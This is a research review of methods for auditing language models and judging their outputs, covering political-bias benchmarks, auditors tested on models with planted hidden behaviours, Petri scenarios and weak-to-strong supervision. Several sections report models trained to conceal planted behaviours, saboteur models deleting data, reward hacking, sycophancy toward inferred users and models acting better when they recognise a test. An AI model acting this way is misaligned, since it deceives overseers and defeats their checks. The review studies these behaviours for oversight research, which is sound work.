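Both claims depend on the judge. If GPT-5 thinking rates its own way of covering a topic as complete, newer models that write similarly will seem to have improved. The 0.01% figure also depends on how rarely people ask political questions, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

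OpenAI did write reference answers to illustrate its idea of objectivity, and used them to check the judge's scores while developing the test. Even these answers don't score zero, so a score of 0.05 means little until we know how the judge scores answers that OpenAI considers objective.

### A balanced text that scored as left-leaning

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to limit the effect of the judges' politics by choosing judges that lean in different directions. Eight models acted out 20 scenarios on subjects such as forming a union or free healthcare, under growing pressure to take a side. The judges were Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early trials had been the most right-leaning, the most left-leaning and fairly central, respectively. The judges agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 (the weighting penalises large disagreements more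 than small ones).

The judges gave each reply a mark from 0 to 20 for ten traits, five that the researchers associate with the left and five with the right. The overall score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,(x_k - 10)$$

where $x_k$ is the mark for a trait and $w_k$ is its weight, positive for traits of the left and negative for traits of the right. Scores run from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

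The researchers also gave the judges three control texts. A left-leaning text scored 50.1 on average and a right-leaning one −62.3. A balanced text scored 15.5, left of center, with little variation between judges (standard deviation 1.6). Three judges picked for their different politics all scored it as left-leaning.

The obvious explanation is that all three judges share a lean, but the scoring formula could produce most of the 15.5 points without one. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a trait of the left, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a trait of the right, with a weight of −1. A balanced text is likely to be nuanced and not very certain. If fair judges gave it 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and 10 for everything else, its score would be

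$$0.875 \times (18 - 10) - 1 \times (4 - 10) = 7 + 6 = 13$$

The same two traits affect the models' scores. By this formula, they account for 7.7 points of Grok's 17.8-point lean to the right, so its bluntness makes it look considerably more conservative.

If the balanced text marks the true centre, every score should move 15.5 points to the right. The effect of this correction is unclear because the paper contains two inconsistent sets of scores. In one, the seven models other than Grok score between 24.8 and 38.6, so they would still lean left after the correction. In the other, they score between 14.2 and 27.6, so most would be only slightly left of the balanced text and Gemini would be just to its right.

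The correction also assumes that the shift is the same for every text, but the other two controls suggest it isn't. If they are equally partisan, the centre should be midway between their scores, at −6.1, which is on the right. Three texts are too few to settle this, and the paper doesn't report who wrote them or whether people from both parties thought the middle one was balanced.

Amayuelas and colleagues measure slant without relying on an outside definition of the political centre. They had each model write the case for a policy, the case against it, and some neutral passages, all in the same language. A simple classifier learned to separate the two cases and then placed the neutral passages between them. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where these passages fell, and the choice of model for only 12%. But the wording of individual prompts made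 a much bigger difference than either, so a single reply is a poor guide to a model's position.

This method shows whether a model's middle position shifts between languages, but not whether that position is fair. For example, if a model can write only a weak case against immigration, its scale is already distorted at one end.

### Hiding the names of the countries

Political judgments often involve names that a judge may have strong associations with. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether these associations affected their judge. They wrote two versions of each account of an imaginary violation of international law, such as a war crime, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Both versions contain the same facts, so this is a cleaner comparison than asking a model to argue for two different policies.

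Seven openly available models, none of them Claude models, responded to 5,600 pairs in total. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair from 0 to 15 on how differently the two responses treated the countries. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

Two long responses always differ somewhat, so the researchers used fictional countries and real countries without recent conflicts as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

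Claude's own associations with countries such as Russia or Israel could have produced this difference. To test this, the researchers hid the country names in some of the prompts and responses and had Claude score them again. The masked and unmasked scores agreed at .97, where 1 is perfect, compared with .99 when Claude scored the unmasked text twice. Hiding the names lowered the scores for real rivals by only 0.20 points more than it lowered those for fictional countries.

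The judge's reaction to names therefore can't explain most of Qwen's 2.11 points. It could explain a good part of Gemma's 0.50, although the two comparisons don't use exactly the same controls. Masking may also be incomplete, since a response can reveal the country by mentioning its history or allies.

A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the models' verdicts. On the half chosen at random, Claude's kappa with the people was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two people. On the full set, which included pairs chosen because they were contentious, the figures were 0.50 and 0.75. Claude was therefore a reasonable substitute for a person on typical pairs, but less so on contentious ones.

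Some of the clearest differences between models didn't depend on fine judgments about tone. In the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries 22.3% of the time, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so 14.2% of the time. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Both Qwen models also treated the two countries especially unevenly when one was China.

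### Targets that adapt to the questioner

The auditor can influence the result before any judge sees an answer. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, varied only what the person asking said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses. For most questions, they compared the models' choices with those of Democrats and Republicans in Pew Research Center surveys, so no model acted as judge.

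On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time when the questioner gave no identity. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the questioner identified as a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. They asked the models to describe who was probably asking, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In another test, they gave the models 30 very partisan questions and asked them to predict which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner's identity wasn't stated, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for a progressive questioner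 and 19% for a conservative one.

The researchers' other tests make it doubtful that this assumption explains most of the left lean. If it did, the lean should largely disappear when the questioner is clearly not an academic. But the models still leaned left when the same 30 questions came from an "ordinary American" or a retiree. Their answers moved away from the Democrats' by only about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 when the questioner was a conservative Republican.

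The models may also have taken the conservative's request as an instruction to give a conservative's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of .80). This is weak evidence, because if all the models end up in roughly the same place when a conservative asks, the ones that started furthest left have to move furthest, whatever the reason.

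The large shift itself is real, and it also occurs in more natural conversations. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking a political question. Two judges from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

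On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

An auditor model that plays the user, as Petri does, could therefore get different results depending on the character it invents. If the auditor usually writes like a progressive academic, it may mistake the target's behaviour towards progressive academics for the target's politics. Randomly assigning the auditor a range of political identities would reveal this error.

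Even the format of the question can have a large effect. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeats a *Washington Post* test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments about 80% of the time. The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words, which can leave room for only one side's argument. Without that limit, the figure was 62%, and without any of the *Post*'s standing instructions it was 34%.

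### Ratings by people of different parties

Human ratings can serve as an outside reference for judging slant, and it helps to know which party the raters support. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

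Agreement between the parties makes this stronger evidence than an average rating would be. Republicans might call a neutral answer left-leaning because they are to the right of it, but that doesn't explain why Democrats would do the same. Perceived slant doesn't make an answer inaccurate, though, since a true statement can sound partisan if one party dislikes it.

These ratings are compatible with Anthropic's high scores for even-handedness, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties when asked and still lean left when someone asks an open question. Anthropic's test measures even-handedness in the requested essays, while the Stanford ratings measure something closer to slant in the answers to open questions.

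People's ratings can define neutrality as well as measure departures from it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, and choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. Suppose 80% of the left and 50% of the right approve of one answer, while 65% of each side approve of another. The second answer is more neutral by this definition, even though both have the same average approval.

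A developer could use such ratings to test a judge model. If the judge passes answers that Democrats consider fair and Republicans don't, it leans toward the Democrats' view. None of the tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, or Khetan and Khetan includes such a comparison.

### Consistent judges that miss changes in meaning

A judge could also score well on all the usual consistency checks because it detects little. One that always preferred the first answer, for example, would give the same verdict every time a trial was repeated. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges and reports that those that were consistent across repeated trials were often severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

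Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the difference between consistency and validity in seven judges. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning, and change it when an edit alters the meaning in a way that matters. The judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") or more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided whether each edit made the claim stronger.

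The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Deleting a hedge changed their verdict least often, just 21% of the time.

This could be a serious weakness in a judge of political slant. A model can favour one side by stating that side's arguments without hedges and attaching "some people claim" to the other's, and a judge that overlooks hedges would rate the two answers as balanced. The tests used scientific claims, though, and a judge comparing two political answers side by side might notice more.

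The same method would work for politics. Researchers could start with a left-wing essay and a right-wing essay that people from both parties consider equally good, then remove the best piece of evidence from one of them. A judge that still rates the two essays as equal isn't sensitive enough. They could then restore the evidence and remove an equally important piece from the other essay. If the judge detects the damage to the left-wing essay more often than the damage to the right-wing one, it has a political lean, which the researchers could measure without defining the political centre.

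## Auditors tested on models with planted biases

Political slant has no answer key, but researchers can create one for other biases by training a model to have a particular bias. They then give the model to an auditor that doesn't know what they planted. Because they know the right answer, they can mark an explanation wrong even if it is fluent and matches what the auditor expected to find.

### Planting a bias and training the model to hide it

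Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in particular circumstances.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For some targets, they trained Llama on 3,000 conversations in which a version of Claude Sonnet acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For others, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

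Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. To make the models conceal the behaviours, the researchers collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts, and trained the targets to imitate the rewritten answers. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original confessions, and cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The 56 targets covered every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment training.

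The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target at length and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged the guesses against the true description, and the audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

### A hidden objective and Anthropic's auditing agents

AuditBench extends an earlier experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model being audited had learned to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human researchers found the objective. But a team can audit the same model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

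In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same target to automated agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. This can easily turn into projection, because the final explanation then depends more on the auditor's first guess than on the target. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

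That is less than we might expect from many independent attempts. If each run has a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs will include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). So either the agents often settled on the same wrong ideas, or the process that combined their findings missed some of the right ones.

Two kinds of tool were essential: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search through the target's training data. Both can turn up evidence the auditor wouldn't have thought to ask about. In one example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

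The auditor and the target both came from Anthropic, so the experiment doesn't show how an unrelated auditor would do. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same target, which may have inflated the success rate.

Anthropic tested two other agents on models with planted behaviours. One agent writes a test for a behaviour that researchers name, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used a similar check for Bloom, a tool that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. Anthropic's other agent was not told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

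### Which tools helped on AuditBench

Using only ordinary conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of AuditBench audits. The table shows how some additional tools changed this rate.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
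| Target completes many answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary conversation (34.5% to 35.0%). In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw-text completion, the auditor never used it.

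These methods depend less on the auditor guessing what to ask. An auditor has little reason to suspect that a model treats Anthropic's employees differently, and Claude rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. But when the target wrote messages as the user, some of its invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one target and 14 of 16 of another.

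Other tools led auditors to suspect the wrong behaviours. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Auditors that read the Petri summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions as those that didn't, and half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Auditors without the summaries almost never raised self-preservation. Targets altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, which also misled auditors.

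Auditors sometimes misdiagnosed a bias even when they had good evidence of it. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is a well-known fault of language models, so the auditors may have fitted an unfamiliar behaviour into a category they already had.

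Claude and Llama come from different developers, but half of the targets had learned their behaviour from conversations written by Claude. This connection didn't make them easy to audit. The hardest targets were those trained on Claude's conversations and given the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. On targets trained on documents, raw-text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the connection to Claude, though, because the two kinds of target also learned from different kinds of material.

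### Wrong guesses and innocent models

The AuditBench score does not penalise wrong guesses, so an auditor that makes nine wrong guesses and one correct one gets full marks. An auditor could even do fairly well without talking to the target. If it always submitted the same ten common faults of AI models, and these happened to cover five of the 14 planted behaviours, it would succeed in 36% of audits, about the same as Claude did with ordinary conversation.

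Claude was clearly doing more than guessing from a fixed list, because a fixed list would score the same whichever tools the auditor had. But the example shows why 35.5% is hard to interpret without a baseline. One option is to score the guesses about each target against the behaviours planted in the other targets. If guesses about the flattering model match the pro-Russian model's planted behaviour just as well, they aren't a diagnosis of either model.

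Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an auditor could correctly report a fault that nobody planted and still be marked wrong.

Researchers can measure false accusations more directly by including harmless models in the test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions as controls. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five, and a researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to study the results.

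The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. Coin flips would get all five right only one time in 32, so this is decent evidence for a small test. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal".

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The harmless models also misbehaved sometimes, so two saboteurs' average scores looked no worse than theirs.

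Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated auditor would have caught the saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the harmless versions would probably have been flagged too, because they also scored significantly worse than the released model.

### Whether planted biases resemble natural ones

Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a bias changes a small part of the model and can leave traces that interpretability tools detect. A bias that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Somebody could also describe each planted behaviour in a sentence before the audit began, which may not be possible for a natural bias.

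Auditors' success depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of AuditBench target and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind is closer to a natural bias, so we can't use either figure to estimate how often an auditor would find a natural bias.

These experiments also don't test an auditor that shares the target's bias, which is the case that matters most for projection. Claude Haiku 4.5 presumably has no secret loyalty to Russia, so that loyalty will stand out when it audits a target that does. An auditor with the same loyalty may find nothing unusual to report. Researchers could test this by planting the same bias in the auditor and the target, then comparing the results with those from an unbiased auditor.

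### How Petri's scenarios take shape

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Each audit starts from a person's idea of what might go wrong, and the auditor model invents the details.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that vague instructions often led the auditor to invent implausible details. Such details can give away the test, and many capable models can recognise a test and may behave better during one. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes led to a median 47.3% drop in signs that Claude models knew they were being tested.

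The changes also made several targets less likely to take drastic action nobody had asked for. That may not mean they behaved better, because some seem to have missed the temptations, which the rewritten scenarios placed later and surrounded with mundane material. How often a fault appears therefore depends partly on how prominent the auditor makes the opportunity for it. Anthropic accepts that absolute Petri scores mean little, because they depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios, and describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

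A scenario can also prompt the behavior it is meant to test for. In its original Petri experiments, Anthropic placed targets in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' documents. Some models tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they were following narrative patterns more than trying to prevent harm. An auditor that has learned the same patterns will tend to write scenarios that invite this response. The judge may then attribute a strong tendency to report wrongdoing to a target that was mostly completing a familiar story.

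The Petri 2.0 comparison varied both the auditor and the judge. It ran 181 instructions with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges from different developers scored every transcript. Many checks vary only the judge. Petrova and Burden, for example, found negligible family preference by rescoring existing transcripts, so their result doesn't measure bias in the auditor's choice of questions.

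### What the auditor reads before it starts

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the auditor's choices matter. It ran Petri with two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three models from other developers served as judges. The behaviours included reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task.

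Some auditors received no extra material. Others could consult either a real codebase for inspiration or transcripts of the target's answers on an existing test of reward hacking. The table gives the average reward-hacking scores on a scale of 1 to 10, each based on about 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
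| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same Grok target scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1, although nothing about the model had changed.

The auditors had received the abstract of the paper behind the existing test along with the transcripts. When the researchers supplied only the abstract, most of the increase remained, so the auditors had apparently learned what reward hacking looks like and how to provoke it, and very little about the target. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts made no clear difference.

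The codebase lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor. It may have limited what Grok could invent, or the more realistic setting may have made the targets behave better. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

A high score can still be informative, because if Grok cheats in a scenario, it is capable of cheating in that kind of scenario, wherever the auditor got the idea. But the score doesn't show how often Grok cheats in ordinary use, and comparing two models is risky if their auditors had different information.

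The results also allow a rough check on whether a model audits itself differently. With no extra material and Grok as auditor, the sycophancy scores were 2.4 for Grok and 7.4 for DeepSeek, a gap of about 5 points. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, they were 3.4 and 5.7, a gap of only 2.4 points. Grok may therefore be worse at finding situations that make Grok sycophantic. But for reward hacking the difference was reversed and well within the margin of error, so there is no general pattern. An auditor can also influence the result through the persona it adopts, since targets adapt to who seems to be asking, as the political tests showed.

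### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

An auditor can save effort by asking the target to describe itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how accurate these descriptions are by measuring 12 models on nine sets of tests and asking each model to predict its own behaviour. In the sycophancy test, for example, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. The researchers then calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, averaged over models and tests.

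| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

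Asking models about themselves worked no better than asking them about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 for other models' predictions is higher partly because averaging several predictions removes some of the noise in each. When Blandfort and Pawar compared single models, a model's answers matched its own behaviour (0.27) barely better than other models' behaviour (0.25).

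The one clear effect of asking about "you" appeared on tests where a high rate is harmful. There, models that saw only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most capable models in the study showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

When Claude Sonnet 4 read a record of a model's past behaviour, its predictions were somewhat better than those of the model reading its own record, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. Predictions based on the average behaviour of other models, which use no information about the model in question, had a much higher correlation of 0.53. An auditor could therefore write a fluent and fairly accurate profile of a target that only describes AI assistants in general.

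A generic description works better when models differ less. The average of other models predicted very well which subjects would be hard for a given model (0.83), because hard subjects are mostly the same across models. It did not predict results on one test of whether agents break the policies in their instructions (−0.09), where models differ a lot. An auditor's profile is more convincing if it predicts behaviour that varies this much between models. Researchers could also check whether a profile written for model A predicts A's behaviour better than B's.

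### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Nobody had planted a bias, so the testers had no known answer to check their findings against. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

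OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, and some of the tests reflected their origins. In one, simulated users tried to talk a model out of its standing instructions. OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had developed by looking for weaknesses in particular models, mainly OpenAI's own. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but the test wasn't designed to find Claude's weaknesses.

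Another test measured resistance to harmful requests, and the automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader often made mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. In one example, a landlord asked for a respectable way to present discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria and said to apply them equally to everyone. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. This looks like projection, since the verdict seems to reflect the grader's idea of a proper refusal more than the content of the answer.

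Reading the answers can't settle every disagreement. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. OpenAI counts the refusals as a limit on Claude's usefulness, but a developer more worried about false statements could read the same results in Claude's favour.

The exchange also included questions that the target's own developer might not have asked. OpenAI writes that Anthropic's tests covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour.

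## Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Language models can produce programs, proofs and analyses that the people responsible for them can't check without help. *Scalable oversight* means getting reliable supervision of work that the supervisor couldn't have done. One plan is for a weaker model that people already trust to judge the stronger model's work. For example, a developer might have last year's model score the new model's answers during training. The weaker model will sometimes reject answers that are better than its own, so its verdicts must also provide useful information.

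### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Six models answered 200 questions, most of them about business and finance, and experts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges and chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The table gives their agreement with the experts beyond chance (kappa). A reference is a sample answer that the judge can consult.

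| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

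An expert's reference restored most of the agreement, so the judges could follow the answers well enough and mainly lacked the right answer to compare them with. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o did without one. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder to judge for other reasons too.

The reference has to be correct, though. The researchers checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 when given the experts' references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. People can therefore save effort by checking a model's answer instead of writing their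 own, but they still need to be able to tell whether it is correct.

### How much checking a weaker judge can save

People can often check a few hundred answers even if they can't check a million. They could let a judge mark all the answers, check a random sample to see how far off the judge's marks are, and correct the overall score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much checking this can save.

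Let *b* be the share of the target's answers that are right, and *a* the share of the judge's marks that are right. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited marks from the judge, the checked sample is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size. Dorner and colleagues prove that if *a* is at least one half but no greater than *b*, then ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the checking.

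Suppose the judge and the target are equally accurate, so that out of 1,000 answers, the target gets 100 wrong and the judge marks 100 incorrectly. If the judge misses 30 of the target's mistakes, it catches the other 70. Its remaining 70 errors must be right answers that it rejected. It therefore rejects 140 answers, half of which are wrong. Half of the rejections are justified however many mistakes the judge misses, and fewer than half are justified if the judge is less accurate than the target.

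The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges of this target. The last column shows how many checked answers, combined with unlimited marks from the judge, would give the same precision as 1,000 checked answers alone.

| Judge's accuracy | Mistakes caught (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Target's accuracy according to the judge | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
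| 90% | 100 | 100 | 80% | 556 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 90% | 802 |
| 98% | 100 | 20 | 88% | 185 |

The judge in the middle row gets the target's overall accuracy exactly right, but it saves less checking than the judge above it, whose estimate is 10 points too low. A judge that approved everything would also be 90% accurate, but it would save no checking. People can measure and subtract a constant bias, but they can't correct marks that only loosely match the truth.

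The theorem assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that people check a random sample, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, with no information about which questions are difficult for it. Its condition is most plausible when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, a model that is weaker overall may still judge answers more accurately than the target model produces them, in which case the limit no longer applies.

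In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised the factor somewhat, but it still didn't reach 2 for models as good as the judge.

Without correction, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades two models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge gives A 95 points and B 85, because B correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong.

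The theorem limits how precisely people can measure a target's average accuracy, not whether a weak judge can find particular mistakes. With the judge in the top row of the table, a person who checked only the 200 rejected answers would find all 100 mistakes. But they would also have to check some approved answers before trusting the judge not to miss any.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

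A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard experiment. A small model learns a task and labels new examples, then a larger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes. The larger model can become more accurate than the small model that labelled its data.

A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because some mistakes are hard to learn. If the teacher mislabels film reviews at random, the student has no pattern of errors to learn and does best by learning what makes a review positive. If the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn that rule as easily as a correct one. Students therefore tend not to pick up random errors, but they can pick up a systematic bias. If the teacher later judged the student, it would accept the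 answers that follow its own rule.

Researchers measure success by comparing the student with the same strong model trained on correct labels (the ceiling):

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A value of 0 means that the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Goel and colleagues ran this experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the teachers, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling, so the students closed about 46% of the gap between the teachers and the ceiling. The teachers were "weak" mainly in size. They had already trained on the task, and the larger students scored only 75.1% before learning from them.

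Students improved more when they and their teachers made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −.85, but much of this reflected how much more accurate the teacher was to begin with. After the researchers adjusted for that, the correlation was −.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

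When the teacher was wrong but the strong model trained on correct labels was right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they weren't simply copying their teachers. When the teacher was right and that strong model was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed from teacher to student, although some of it may be luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely get exactly the same questions wrong.

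The students would have reached 89.2% if they had kept everything either model could get right. Measured against that higher ceiling, they recovered only a third of the gap.

A student that agrees with its teacher about everything can't be more accurate than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. According to the same paper, too much training on weak labels can make the student overfit them.

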